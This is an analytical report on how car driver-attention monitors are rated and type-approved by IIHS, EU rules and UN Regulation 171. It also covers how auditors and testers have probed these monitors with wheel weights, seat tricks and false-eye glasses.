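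Test 6 measures escalation when the driver has disengaged completely. For a good grade in attention reminders, the car must give an alert in two forms, such as a sound and a light, within 10 seconds. Within 20 seconds it must add a third form or begin an emergency slowdown. For an acceptable grade, these limits are 15 and 30 seconds. A car is graded marginal if it gives the two-form alert within 15 seconds but neither adds a third form nor begins the slowdown by 30 seconds. It is graded poor if it gives no two-form alert within 15 seconds. IIHS cites evidence that drivers are more likely to notice and respond to an alert that comes in several forms.

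Similar systems can fall on different sides of the limits. Lexus Teammate began its sound and light alerts after 4 seconds and its slowdown after 16, which earned a good grade. Nissan's hands-on ProPILOT Assist gave its first alerts after about 6 seconds but pulsed the brakes, its third form of alert, only at around 21 seconds, so it missed a good grade by about a second. Seven systems gave no alert in two forms within 15 seconds.

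The same run supplies part of the grade for emergency procedures. IIHS checks whether the car begins to slow within 35 seconds, calls for help, and locks the driver out of the system for the rest of the drive. IIHS reasons that a driver who ignores alerts for that long is either in distress or misusing the system. Only General Motors' Super Cruise had all three measures, and three systems had none. The car is supposed to stop or slow to 10 mph or less, but testers end the run once it has slowed by 10 mph, so they do not see whether it does.

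### Turning grades into demerits

Tests 7 to 10 cover other safeguards. They check whether the car changes lanes without the driver's consent, moves off again after a stop when the driver is not looking, and keeps lane centring available when the driver steers a little. Six further checks concern seat belts, automatic emergency braking and lane departure warnings, which should all be in use whenever the automation is. IIHS grades each of the seven categories and converts the grades into demerits. A good grade adds none, and the lower grades add the following:

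| Category | Poor | Marginal | Acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety features | 50 | 30 | 10 |
| Monitoring, reminders and emergency procedures (each) | 30 | 15 | 5 |
| Cooperative steering | 10 | 6 | 3 |
| Resuming after a stop | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Automated lane change | 5 | – | – |

A total of 0 to 9 earns a good overall rating, 10 to 29 acceptable, 30 to 49 marginal, and 50 or more poor. Applying these values to the grades IIHS lists for each system gives the totals below. "Other" combines lane changes, resuming and cooperative steering.

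| System | Monitoring | Reminders | Emergency | Safety features | Other | Total | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexus Teammate | 15 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 21 | Acceptable |
| Nissan ProPILOT Assist (hands-on) | 15 | 5 | 15 | 10 | 0 | 45 | Marginal |
| GM Super Cruise | 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 16 | 46 | Marginal |
| Nissan ProPILOT Assist 2.0 | 30 | 5 | 15 | 0 | 0 | 50 | Poor |
| BMW Active Driving Assistant Pro | 15 | 30 | 5 | 10 | 5 | 65 | Poor |
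| Ford lane centring with cruise control | 5 | 0 | 15 | 50 | 0 | 70 | Poor |
| Ford BlueCruise | 5 | 0 | 15 | 50 | 3 | 73 | Poor |
| Mercedes-Benz Active Distance Assist | 15 | 30 | 5 | 50 | 0 | 100 | Poor |
| Tesla Full Self-Driving (Beta) | 30 | 5 | 5 | 50 | 20 | 110 | Poor |
| Lexus lane tracing with cruise control | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 0 | 120 | Poor |
| Volvo Pilot Assist | 30 | 30 | 15 | 50 | 0 | 125 | Poor |
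| Tesla Autopilot | 30 | 30 | 5 | 50 | 15 | 130 | Poor |
| Genesis Smart Cruise Control | 30 | 30 | 30 | 50 | 0 | 140 | Poor |
| Genesis Highway Driving Assist 2 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 50 | 3 | 143 | Poor |

The overall rating is a bad guide to how well a car monitors its driver. The two Ford systems have the best monitoring grade of all 14 but are rated poor overall. Super Cruise has the worst monitoring grade but a higher overall rating, marginal. Lexus Teammate, at the top of the table, is only marginal at monitoring, meaning it earned credit for just one of the three things IIHS wants a monitor to follow (eyes, head and hands).

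Most of this comes from the safety features category, where a poor grade adds 50 demerits and is enough to make the overall rating poor. If Ford had improved only that grade, to good, BlueCruise would have had 23 demerits and an acceptable rating. IIHS gives the category this weight because seat belts and emergency braking have proven benefits, which partial automation lacks. The NTSB later took a similar view, listing the driver's ability to switch off automatic emergency braking among the deficiencies in Ford's system. The weighting is reasonable for someone choosing a car, but the monitoring grade is more relevant to whether a monitor can be fooled.

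Even that grade gives little weight to deliberate deception. Suppose a car fails only test 5b, the test for drivers who try to fool it. It loses its credit for monitoring hands, so its monitoring grade falls from good to acceptable and it receives 5 demerits. With no other demerits, its overall rating is still good, the highest IIHS gives.

### What the published grades leave out

IIHS publishes grades by category, not results for each test, which makes some grades hard to interpret. It rates Super Cruise poor for monitoring but good for attention reminders, although the system could not have given timely alerts in Test 6 without detecting that the driver had disengaged. The rule on covered cameras may explain this, since a car that fails those tests gets no credit for tracking the eyes and head, even if it tracks them well.

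Most results of the weight test are also hidden, but some can be inferred from the scoring rules. The Mercedes had no cabin camera, and the BMW did not react when testers covered its camera, so neither could earn credit for eyes or head. Both still received a marginal monitoring grade, which requires credit for eyes, head or hands. They must have earned it for hands, which requires passing both 5a and 5b in every run, so both cars passed the weight test, which is meant to catch cheating.

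The eight systems with poor monitoring grades and the two Fords earned no credit for hands. Any of these ten may have failed 5a, 5b or both, so people outside IIHS and the makers can't tell from the grades how many of the cars the weight fooled, which is the result that matters most for circumvention. Publishing the time to the first alert in each run would solve this with almost no effort.

### The makers' replies

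Several makers publicly accepted the criticism. Genesis told Krisher it was quickly improving its system and adding a cabin camera. Nissan said it would work with the institute, and Volvo said it supported efforts to reduce misuse. Mercedes-Benz took the findings seriously but said its system relied on collaboration with the driver. Ford disagreed with the findings but promised to consider them in updates. It pointed out that BlueCruise monitors drivers and warns them repeatedly.

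BMW disagreed about the method. It argued that the system IIHS tested need only consider the steering wheel sensors because it requires hands on the wheel. BMW said its own tests had found no clear advantage in turning on the camera as well. The company uses a camera in a more advanced system that allows hands-free driving.

BMW and IIHS disagree about whether hands on the wheel show that a driver is paying attention. The BMW passed the hands tests, which supports the company's confidence in its wheel sensor, but a driver can hold the wheel while reading a phone on the dashboard. AAA's testing also favoured cameras. BMW has not published its own tests, and the evidence so far supports IIHS.

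### What a fixed routine can catch

The protocol is public and repeatable, so carmakers know what to fix, and they have improved cars in response to IIHS ratings before. In 2022, when IIHS began rating seat belt reminders, 16% of the 2022 models it evaluated earned a good rating, compared with nearly three-quarters of 2025 models (IIHS, 2025).

A maker can also tune a car to a published test without improving it much for other situations. The first results show little sign of this. IIHS published its main criteria in January 2022, more than two years before the grades, and most systems still failed badly. But some of the cars were already on sale when the criteria came out, so their makers had limited time to respond.

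The fixed conditions limit what a pass shows. IIHS tests only in daylight, but both fatal BlueCruise crashes happened at night. The test roads are straight, so the monitor isn't tested with the changing shadows and head movements of a winding road. In the gaze tests the driver looks at the centre of the steering wheel, so they would not cover a phone held in line with the road, which the NTSB's stand-in driver used in Ford's car. Three runs can also easily miss an attack that works only occasionally.

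IIHS also relies on manufacturers for some answers. After Test 6, it asks the manufacturer whether the car calls for help and locks the driver out. It relies on the owner's manual or the manufacturer's word for how the car handles lane changes. For systems that work only on certain mapped roads, the protocol requires the manufacturer to verify performance in several more tests, including Test 6.

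A rating can depend on these answers. Testers saw the Lexus begin its slowdown, but its acceptable grade for emergency procedures required a second measure, either the call or the lockout. Without credit for that measure, its total would rise from 21 to 31 and its overall rating would fall to marginal, leaving no system rated acceptable. If IIHS counted only Super Cruise's slowdown, its total would rise from 46 to 61 and its rating would fall from marginal to poor. Nothing suggests that Toyota or General Motors gave false answers. But testers can easily check a lockout by trying to switch the automation back on, and a rating that depends on a lockout should include that step.

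### How current the results are

The grades cover cars from model years 2021 to 2024. Each applies only to the model tested, even if the maker uses the same system name in other cars. IIHS tested both Tesla systems on software version 2023.7.10, which predates the company's December 2023 recall. Harkey said in 2024 that many fixes needed only a software update and that makers were already preparing them, so a current car may do much better than the version in the table.

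IIHS does not appear to have published newer grades. Its ratings page still lists the same 14 systems, and its announcements between May and October 2026 include crash ratings and awards but no new safeguard ratings.

IIHS now says on its ratings page that a good system cannot be used above 80 mph. Version I of the protocol has no such test and no demerits for speed, and the 2022 criteria did not mention speed either. IIHS's *Test protocols and technical information* still lists Version I as current, although it includes revisions to other protocols from as late as February 2026. A revision may be coming. The new limit would matter to Ford, because BlueCruise in the crashed Mach-Es switched from hands-free to hands-on mode above 80 mph and could then cruise at up to 113 mph.

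A bad grade may soon matter more to automakers because IIHS plans to add driver attention systems to the criteria for its Top Safety Pick+ award. The change is one of several measures against risky driving that IIHS expects to introduce by 2030.

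## What approval authorities test and what they take from the maker

In Europe, Japan and many other places, a maker needs type approval, which is official permission to sell a vehicle model. An approval authority can therefore keep a car off the market, while IIHS can only give it a poor grade. The authority grants approval after tests and a review of documents. For attention monitors, it relies mostly on documents the maker writes.

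### One sample car and a file of documents

*UN Regulation No 171* (2024), the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) rule for partial automation, sets out the usual procedure. The maker applies to the approval authority of a country that uses the regulation, and submits a description of the system and a car representative of the type. The authority can leave the tests to a technical service, a laboratory it has designated for this work. Before granting approval, the authority must also check that the maker has a way to keep production cars the same as the approved type. If the type meets the requirements, the authority gives it an approval number, and every car of that type carries a mark with the number and a code for the country. Other countries that use the regulation normally accept the approval, so a monitor tested by one laboratory and approved by one authority can be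 sold in many countries.

How an authority checks a requirement depends partly on its wording. In Regulation 171, "the system shall" means the system must always comply, including in every relevant test. "Shall aim to" allows for circumstances where the system cannot comply. "Shall be designed to" introduces requirements that are hard to test directly, so an assessor analyses the design instead. The central duty, to keep the driver engaged with driving, uses "shall be designed to", although the detailed timings that support it use "the system shall".

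### The drowsiness rule and its human participants

The EU requires a drowsiness warning in vehicles that can exceed 70 km/h. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1341* (2021) states that neither a set of defined tests nor a programmable machine imitating a driver can fully evaluate these warnings. The systems infer a driver's state indirectly, often from steering, and the effects of drowsiness vary between people. The maker therefore runs a trial with people and gives the results to the technical service.

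At least ten drivers take part, none of whom may have helped to develop the system. They drive in a simulator, or on a road with a safety backup such as a second driver with a set of pedals. About every five minutes they rate their own sleepiness on the nine-point Karolinska scale. A warning counts as a hit if the rating just before or after it is 7 or higher. If a rating reaches 8 and no warning comes, that is normally a miss. Each driver's results then give a score:

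> Sensitivity = hits ÷ (hits + misses)

The system passes if the average across drivers is above 40%, or at least 35% on an open road. Makers can instead show that the lower end of a 90% confidence interval is above 20%, or slightly less on an open road. The Commission prefers the second option because it guards against a system that works well for only some drivers. It says it chose attainable pass marks because the technology is still immature.

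A system can therefore miss more than half of all drowsy episodes and still pass. With so few drivers, chance also affects the result. Suppose a system detects 30% of episodes on average, and ten drivers each have one episode on an open road. The system must detect at least four of the ten to reach 35%, and it has about a 35% chance of doing so.

Some misses also don't count against the system. If a driver's ratings run 7, 8, 8 without a warning, the system has missed an episode. If they run 7, 8, 7, the result is recorded as an outlier, not a miss, and if they run 7, 8, 6, the data are discarded because the ratings look unreliable. False alarms do not affect the pass mark, so a system that warned everyone every few minutes would score very well, although the technical service could object that the rule also requires makers to minimise errors.

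The technical service reviews the maker's report and may ask for raw data, including data the maker excluded. Its own physical test is much smaller. The maker proposes at least one test protocol that should trigger a warning. The technical service judges whether the protocol makes sense, then runs it. The system passes as soon as it gives a warning. If it gives none, the technical service may repeat the test twice and must analyse the cause of each failure.

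This confirms only that the system in the sample car functions. It provides little evidence of how well the system detects tired people, and none about drivers who try to deceive it, whom the rule does not mention. However, the approval certificate includes a reference to the protocol, so authorities that check cars already on the market can request the protocol and repeat the test.

### The distraction rule and its spot checks

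Distraction warnings became compulsory for new vehicle types on 7 July 2024 and for all new vehicles on 7 July 2026, according to Europalov, a Norwegian site that follows EU law. The technical requirements are in the European Commission's *Annexes to the Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/...* (2023). The regulation is now numbered 2023/2590.

The rule divides the driver's view into three areas, all measured from a fixed reference point for the eyes:

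- Area 1 covers the roof and anything more than 55° to the left or right of straight ahead.
- Area 2 covers the windscreen and windows, plus a margin of 10° around them.
- Area 3 covers everything below a plane that slopes 30° downward from the eyes, except what already belongs to the other two areas.

The system has to warn the driver only when they look into Area 3 for 3.5 or 6 seconds, depending on the car's speed. The maker may enlarge Area 3 but does not have to, so a low screen falls inside it but one mounted high on the dashboard can fall outside.

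The technical service tests the warning with at least one driver, who looks at a series of points in the cabin. The points come from a list of 14 zones, including the knees, the lap, the passenger seat, the instrument cluster and the infotainment display. The test covers each zone the vehicle has, once at 20–35 km/h and once at 50–65 km/h, using a point within Area 3 where possible. The maker proposes the exact points, and the authority may choose their order. The driver keeps looking at each point until the car gives a warning or at least three seconds have passed since the warning was due. The laboratory may keep the car stationary and simulate the speed and the road.

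If a warning never comes, or comes later than the limit plus half a second for measurement error, the laboratory repeats the test up to twice. The point fails only if both repeats fail too. The rule allows repeats because the test driver may not have held their gaze properly. The EU therefore takes the best of up to three attempts, whereas IIHS takes the worst.

The difference is large for a monitor that fails occasionally. Suppose a monitor misses one long glance in five, at random, and the laboratory tests 14 points at two speeds. The chance of three misses in a row at any one point and speed is 0.2³, or 0.8%, so the chance of passing all 28 measurements is 0.992²⁸, or about 80%. A monitor that missed half of all glances would pass only about 2% of the time, so the spot check does catch very bad monitors. Misses are probably not random, though, and a monitor that never registers a glance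 at one knee would fail every time.

The monitor must also have classified the driver as undistracted for at least 60 seconds before the first point and for 15 seconds before each of the others. The procedure tests single, unbroken glances, so it cannot expose a resetting timer like the one in the San Antonio crash. The technical requirements do little to close this gap. A brief flick of the eyes out of Area 3 and back must not reset the count, but the maker decides how brief, and the minimum is 50 milliseconds, so a half-second look at the road could still reset it.

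### Glasses, masks and the maker's list of limitations

The drivers in the spot check are unusually easy to monitor. Unless the maker chooses to allow it, they have no glasses, hat, mask or facial hair. Their eyes must also be close to the reference point, within 100 mm lengthwise and 50 mm vertically under the standard option.

Approval authorities rely on the maker's documents for drivers they don't test themselves. The maker must describe the monitor's limitations and supply evidence from repeated tests with human drivers. It must state how many people took part, who they were and how it selected them, and whether the system works for a representative part of the EU's driving population. Unlike the drowsiness rule, the distraction rule sets no minimum number of participants or minimum detection rate for these trials. Makers report their own acceptance ranges, and the technical service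 must judge whether those ranges are good enough.

If the driver's face is partly hidden but the monitor still works within the maker's declared limits, it may take up to 1.5 seconds longer to give a warning. If it can no longer find enough of the face, the maker must inform the driver of this limitation, but can do so in writing, and the car need not show anything at the time. A monitor could therefore stop working for a driver in a face mask and still comply, as long as the maker had disclosed this.

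The rules are stricter for a covered camera. If something blocks the sensor for more than a short time, the monitor must detect the blockage and show a constant failure warning. At a minimum, it must do this when the sensor measures no light.

The technical service also sees more than the authority that grants the approval. Makers must list every input that their drowsiness and distraction systems use, but the technical service may not pass the list of secondary measures on to the authority, presumably to protect trade secrets. An authority that later suspected a defeat device might therefore not know all the signals the software could respond to.

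Euro NCAP, the consumer programme that gives new cars in Europe their star ratings, also combines a maker's dossier with spot checks. In its 2026 assessment of driver engagement, the dossier must cover a range of drivers, eyewear and partly covered faces. This is sensible because no outside laboratory could practically test every combination of face, glasses and light in every car. But the quality of the evidence depends on which participants the maker chooses and how honestly it reports failures, so the spot checks should include difficult combinations.

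### Regulation 171: hands, eyes and a forced stop

The EU distraction warning may switch off while a partial automation system, which UNECE calls a driver control assistance system, is active and has its own suitable monitor. Regulation 171, which entered into force in September 2024, sets the requirements for such monitors.

The automation may start only if the driver is in the seat with the belt fastened and the system can monitor them. The system must then track both hands and eyes. The driver counts as disengaged as soon as their hands leave the wheel, or when their gaze or head points away from every area relevant to driving. The maker specifies these areas but must leave out the dashboard and instrument panel. Head direction can replace gaze when the monitor cannot read the eyes, or when head direction shows disengagement sooner.

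Above 10 km/h, a driver who keeps looking away receives the following alerts, at the latest:

1. After 5 seconds, the car tells the driver to look at the road.
2. After 8 seconds, it repeats this more strongly, with a sound or a vibration.
3. After 13 seconds, it tells the driver to take over the steering at once.
4. After 18 seconds, it treats the driver as unavailable and begins to bring itself to a safe stop.

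At 120 km/h, the car travels about 170 metres before the first alert and 600 metres before it begins to stop. The sequence for hands off the wheel is slower. The first reminder comes after 5 seconds, or 10 if the monitor can confirm that the driver is watching the road. A stronger one follows within 10 seconds, and the car must begin to stop no more than 10 seconds after that.

The driver counts as attentive again after looking back for as long as the situation requires, and for at least 200 milliseconds. Unlike the EU distraction rule, Regulation 171 also requires the maker to deal with repeated short looks away, for example by demanding a longer look at the road or giving the next alert immediately. The Ford in San Antonio had no such rule. However, the regulation sets no maximum number of glances, so its strength depends on what each authority accepts.

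The required lockout is weaker than the one IIHS wants. The maker has to stop the driver from switching the automation back on until the car is next started, but only after inattention has triggered more than one forced stop. A driver can therefore ignore the full sequence of alerts once and keep using the system.

UNECE combines several kinds of validation because no test programme could cover every situation in which people use these systems. Assessors audit the maker's documents, the technical service carries out physical tests on a track and on public roads, and the maker monitors the system after sale and reports to the authority. An annex sets out when an authority can trust simulations. The maker must document the driver monitor and its alerts and demonstrate them to the authority.

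A combination like this suits attention monitoring better than a fixed routine alone, since each part can reveal something the others miss. An audit can find a timer that resets too easily, and a drive on a public road can show how well the monitor works in low sun. But the parts are not independent, because the maker's account of the system helps the authority choose its tests. A weakness that the maker has overlooked or left out may therefore go untested.

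### How far the rules cover circumvention

Regulation 171 comes closest to naming circumvention, requiring the maker to take effective measures against "reasonably foreseeable misuse by the driver" and against unauthorised changes to the system's software and hardware. Its general requirements do not list any class of attack, such as weights on the wheel or pictures of faces, and do not mention liveness detection. A wheel weight is foreseeable by now, since regulators, researchers and the press have all described it. Two authorities could disagree about whether a false face in front of the camera is equally foreseeable.

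Other provisions help indirectly. The system must detect failures such as a blocked sensor. If it has had no input from the driver for a long time, it must assess whether the driver is disengaged in some other way, such as by checking for drowsiness. An artefact that never moves could trigger such a check. However, if the monitor temporarily cannot judge where the driver is looking, the regulation specifically prohibits the car from leaving its lane, but does not define "temporarily".

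| | EU drowsiness rule | EU distraction rule | UN Regulation 171 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical test | The maker's own protocol, up to three runs | Long looks at up to 14 zones, at two speeds | Track and public-road tests; the maker demonstrates the monitor |
| Evidence from the maker | Trial with at least 10 people | Trials with people, no minimum number | Safety concept, design documents and data from use |
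| Pass mark for detection | Average sensitivity above 40% (35% on open roads), or the confidence-interval option | No point missed three times | Time limits for each alert |
| How a driver can lawfully stop the alerts | Switch off the warnings | Switch off the warnings or the system, whichever the maker allows | Switch off the automation |
| Closest reference to circumvention | Blocked sensors; tampering with the failure signal | Blocked sensors; tampering with the failure signal | Foreseeable misuse; unauthorised changes to software and hardware |

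Whether drivers can switch the system off helps to explain the differences in the table's last row. A driver who dislikes an EU drowsiness or distraction warning can turn it off until the next start, so has little reason to deceive it. A driver using partial automation can't turn off the monitoring and keep the automation, which creates the market for products that defeat the monitoring. It is therefore reasonable for Regulation 171 to go further than the EU rules. But "foreseeable misuse" is a weak basis for a test, because it leaves each authority to choose the attacks and the number of trials.

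The two references to tampering in the EU rules also cover only the signal that shows a driver or roadside inspector that the monitor has failed. The maker either describes confidentially how it protects that signal from simple changes, or provides a second way to check that the system works. This protects the periodic vehicle inspection but does not protect the monitor's assessment of the driver.

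### The criticism from road safety campaigners

The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road safety group, objected to several of these rules before the UN committee voted on Regulation 171. Mütze (2024), in *New Driver Monitoring Requirements for Assisted Driving*, welcomed the regulation as an improvement on the older UN Regulation 79, which required systems to check only for hands on the wheel. Under the older rule, a car could travel for a minute, or two kilometres at 120 km/h, before the system switched off.

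He objected mainly to the five seconds allowed before the first eyes-on alert. He cited a 2006 study of drivers on real roads that found glances of more than two seconds at least doubled the risk of a crash or near-crash. He wrote that the drafters had presented five seconds as a simplification of the EU's 3.5 seconds plus 1.5. But the extra 1.5 seconds were for exceptional circumstances, and Regulation 171 allows the full five in all circumstances. He asked for 3.5 seconds, or preferably two, but the published regulation kept five.

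Mütze is right that the simplification weakened the limit. It is also odd that the limit is looser for drivers whose cars encourage them to look away. The case for two seconds is less clear. Crash risk is higher after two seconds, but drivers often look away for about that long to read a sign or check a junction, so an alert at that point would cause many false alarms. An alert at 3.5 seconds would cause fewer, and EU cars already have to provide one.

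He also criticised the EU distraction rule for allowing six seconds before a warning at lower speeds, where there are more pedestrians and cyclists. At 49 km/h, a driver can travel 82 metres while looking at their lap before the car has to warn them, compared with 49 metres at 50 km/h.

His claim that cars meeting only the EU minimum would be "virtually useless" goes too far. He wrote that the rule requires systems to detect only looks towards the lap or feet, not towards the dashboard, where people mount phones and use touchscreens. But the spot check includes the infotainment display and instrument cluster when they are low enough to fall within Area 3. The rule does not cover looks towards higher screens. ETSC persuaded the drafters of Regulation 171 to close this gap in that regulation by ruling out the dashboard as a place where drivers may look for long.

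### What changed in 2026

The EU's rules for the two warnings are becoming international. In March 2026, the committee that votes on UN vehicle regulations adopted a distraction-warning rule, based on the EU text, by 35 votes to none. *Advanced Driver Distraction Warning (ADDW) systems* (2026), a page on the regulation-tracking site GlobalAutoRegs, lists it as Regulation 183. The drowsiness rule became Regulation 182 by the same vote, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Driver Drowsiness and Attention Warning (DDAW) System* (2026). Countries outside the EU that adopt these regulations will have a ready-made test, but if the text stays close to the EU's, they will also be adopting its best-of-three scoring and its use of test drivers without glasses.

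Regulation 171 has been changing faster. The first series of amendments came from a 2024 proposal, described in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2024), to let cars begin manoeuvres themselves and skip hands-on requests. The second, the 02 series, extends such manoeuvres to roads other than motorways and strengthens monitoring of disengagement. The UN committee adopted it in June 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)* (2026).

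At a January 2026 meeting of the UN working party on automated vehicles, China's representative asked whether anyone had evidence that earlier versions of the regulation were safe enough, and whether anyone had evaluated them before amending them again. Norway raised a similar question. According to the minutes in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026), the chair of the drafting group replied that each series of amendments added new uses and was not meant to correct safety deficiencies. The chair of the working party did not answer the question but said that the working party would welcome safety data from all delegations. Norway's representative welcomed the better driver monitoring but said that hands-free driving and self-initiated manoeuvres might bring these systems too close to fully automated ones.

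China told the same meeting that it was developing its own national standard for these systems while following the UN's work closely. China will not be able to copy every UN provision. In May, a Chinese expert said the UN's proposed category of "highway-like roads" did not fit China's road classification.

That category matters for monitoring because it determines where a car may stop asking the driver to hold the wheel. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026) defines it to include roads with at least two lanes, a speed limit of 80 km/h or more, a physical barrier between directions, and no junctions or crossings at road level. The same source describes a proposal that would let cars withhold hands-on requests on these roads at up to 130 km/h.

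Carmakers want this extension. In May 2026 their international association, OICA, submitted its own text on withholding hands-on requests on highway-like roads, but later drafts replaced it. According to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), the proposal would let countries refuse approvals under the older rules for cars with this feature from September 2029. It covered when and where a car should prompt its driver, but not how well the monitor should resist deception.

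If a car no longer requires hands on the wheel, it loses a cross-check on the camera, so a single successful presentation attack could be enough to fool the system. Stronger gaze monitoring makes up for this only if it includes liveness detection.

In May, the working party adopted amended versions of the supplements to the original Regulation 171 and to its first series of amendments, and the UN committee is due to vote on them in November 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADAS task force status report to GRVA* (2026). The supplement to the original text would clarify how monitors assess visual engagement and what the basic and extended tests require, and would add a paragraph on tests whose results are not repeatable (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). The drafting group has paused its work and asked for feedback from those who have applied the regulation.

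## Adversarial testing beyond a fixed list

UN Regulation 171 requires makers to address foreseeable misuse but doesn't specify which kinds, and the IIHS routine repeats a short list of known tricks in every car. Neither helps an auditor find a weakness nobody has described yet. In adversarial testing, the auditor acts as a driver who wants the alerts to stop, and keeps changing the attack until one works or the budget runs out. Security engineers call this penetration testing. ISO/IEC (2020), an international standard for evaluating biometric products, treats penetration testing separately from ordinary functional tests and has testers vary the artefacts they use in attacks.

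### Deciding who the attacker is

An auditor starts with an attacker model, a description of who the attacker is, what they know and what resources they have. ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Biometric presentation attack detection* (2023) calls an attacker's capability "attack potential" and bases it on knowledge, proficiency, resources and motivation. The standard covers attacks on sensors such as fingerprint readers and face cameras, but most of its ideas also apply to driver monitors.

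Some laboratories divide attack potential into tiers. iBeta, a testing company, sets its tiers by the time, skill, equipment and cost needed to build an artefact, according to VU Security's *ISO/IEC 30107-3*. VU Security adds that the standard has no levels, although vendors often write as if it did. A buyer who reads that a product "passed Level 1" should therefore check which laboratory defined that level.

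For a driver monitor, the budgets might look like this (the figures are invented):

| Attacker | Time | Money | Skill and access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impatient driver | 10 minutes | Nothing | Learns from the alerts |
| Persistent owner | A month of evenings | $200 | Follows advice from other owners |
| Seller of a circumvention product | 6 months | $20,000 | Buys several cars and tests prototypes |
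| Research laboratory | 1 year | $200,000 | Takes the hardware apart and studies the software |

The auditor should record both how hard each attack is to find and how hard it is to repeat, because someone who buys a way to fool the system doesn't need the seller's skill to use it. An attack that takes a laboratory a month to find is still a serious problem if any driver can then repeat it in a minute.

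The auditor also has to define a successful attack before starting. A reasonable definition is that the automation runs for 60 seconds without an alert while the tester is not watching the road. Without a fixed duration, an attack can look successful only because the normal delay before the first alert hasn't ended.

### Searching by sensor, then in combination

Listing attacks by sensor makes it harder to overlook a whole class.

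| Part of the monitor | Class of attack | Sign that it worked |
|---|---|---|
| Seat and belt switches | Making an empty seat seem occupied | The automation runs without a driver |
| Torque sensor | Force that does not come from a hand | No hands-on reminder |
| Touch-sensitive wheel | Contact that does not come from a hand | No hands-on reminder |
| Camera view | Blocking the lens or hiding the face | Checking stops without an alert |
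| Face and gaze software | Showing an artefact or disguising the eyes | The software reports a driver who is watching the road |
| Timer and alerts | Behaviour timed to restart the count | Long inattention without escalation |

These six classes give 15 pairs and 20 groups of three. Few audits can try them all, so it helps to know how the software combines its sensors. If the monitor requires hands on the wheel as well as eyes on the road, each attack may fail on its own while a pair succeeds, and an auditor who tried only single attacks would wrongly call the system robust. Even without seeing the code, the auditor can often find out whether the monitor requires both or accepts either one by holding the wheel while looking away, then watching the road with hands off the wheel.

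Finding an attack and measuring how often it works require separate trials. During a search, testers adjust the attack after every attempt, so the attempts are not independent and are weak evidence of the final version's success rate. The best of 50 variations is also likely to have done well partly by chance. After the search, the auditor should stop changing the attack and measure its success rate in new trials, preferably with testers who did not develop it.

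The log should include failed attacks, because the next auditor needs to know what has already been tried, and a software update may make an old attack work again. For each attempt, testers need to record the software version, the lighting, the tester, the time to the first alert and how far the system escalated its response.

### Three early exercises

Publications and motoring organisations ran simple versions of this testing in 2021. The results are too old to describe current cars, but the test designs are still useful.

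Consumer Reports (2021), an American product-testing organisation, tried to make one Tesla Model Y drive with nobody in the driver's seat. Two trained testers used a half-mile closed track with safety crews present, and never exceeded 30 mph. They used a combined attack, imitating a hand on the wheel and satisfying the car's belt and door checks. Autopilot repeatedly steered the car up and down the track with the driver's seat empty, and gave no warning.

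A test on one car can prove that an attack is possible, but this one could not show how often the attack worked, whether it worked at motorway speed or whether other makes resisted it better. Consumer Reports also said that the test offered no specific insight into the fatal Tesla crash in Texas that had prompted it a few days earlier. The car had a cabin camera, but Tesla did not yet use it to monitor the driver in real time. About a month later, an owner posted release notes describing software that used the camera to detect inattention. The result may therefore have gone out of date within weeks, at least for cars with the new software.

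Kelly Funkhouser, one of the two testers, suspected that other makers' cars might have the same weakness. The magazine *Car and Driver* tested 17 vehicles that summer and found that they did. Oliva (2021), in *Turns Out You Can Trick All Driver-Assist Systems, Not Just Tesla's*, summarised the results:

- With the driver's belt unbuckled at 60 mph, Subaru's system switched off at once, and the Tesla and the Cadillac braked to a halt. Most of the others did nothing, according to CleanTechnica's *Tricking Driver-Assist Systems On 17 Vehicles*.
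- With hands off the wheel, five makes shut the automation down within 21 seconds. The Hyundai took 91 seconds and covered a mile and a half.
- A weight on the wheel fooled most of the cars, but not the BMW or the Mercedes-Benz, which sensed touch.
- Eyewear with false eyes fooled the infrared camera of Cadillac's Super Cruise, the only system in the test that allowed extended hands-free driving.
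- Every car kept driving after the tester had left the driver's seat.

The last result is hard to interpret. If the weight did not fool the BMW and the Mercedes-Benz, they should eventually have detected the missing hands. They may have kept driving only until the hands-off timer ran out, but neither summary includes how long any car kept going. The summaries also differ on the method. Oliva mentions a weight on the seat in most cars, while CleanTechnica mentions a weight on the wheel.

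*Car and Driver* tested several brands, which was much fairer to Tesla than testing a single Tesla. CleanTechnica, whose writer disclosed owning less than one Tesla share, made this point and called Consumer Reports' earlier article something of a hit job. That seems unfair, since Consumer Reports had described the weakness correctly and warned that other makes might share it. But with about one car per brand and no published success rates, *Car and Driver* could show only that the problem was widespread. Its test also included just one attack on a camera, because most of the cars monitored the driver through the steering wheel.

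### What AAA measured on a real motorway

AAA's *Effectiveness of Driver Monitoring Systems* (2022) compared two cars that monitored the driver with an infrared camera, a Cadillac Escalade and a Subaru Forester, with two that relied on the steering wheel, a Hyundai Santa Fe and a Tesla Model 3. Four researchers drove them on a 12-mile stretch of California toll road at 63 mph, by day and at night. A second researcher watched the traffic from the passenger seat, and another car drove ahead to shield the test car. Each condition lasted ten minutes. When an alert came, the driver looked up and held the wheel for about five seconds before resuming the test.

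In two of the conditions, drivers took their hands off the wheel without trying to deceive the monitor, and either looked down with the head still facing forward or turned the head and eyes towards the centre console. The camera systems gave an alert after 5 to 8 seconds on average, about 50 seconds sooner than the steering-based ones. This gap shows how much sooner the camera systems responded to ordinary inattention, but it does not show that they are harder to fool.

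In the third condition, the researchers tried to prevent alerts using only steering inputs and movements of the head and eyes. They used no objects. Both kinds of monitor did far worse:

| Average time between alerts | Camera systems | Steering-based systems |
|---|---|---|
| Looking away, no deception | 5–8 s | Nearly a minute |
| Active circumvention | 135 s | 339 s |

At 65 mph, a car travels more than two miles in 135 seconds and about six in 339. The researchers still found the cameras harder to beat. To avoid camera alerts, they had to glance at the road now and then, so a driver using the same approach would see some of the traffic. But a monitor that reacts to a passive driver within eight seconds and takes more than two minutes to react to one actively trying to fool it is not usefully resistant to circumvention.

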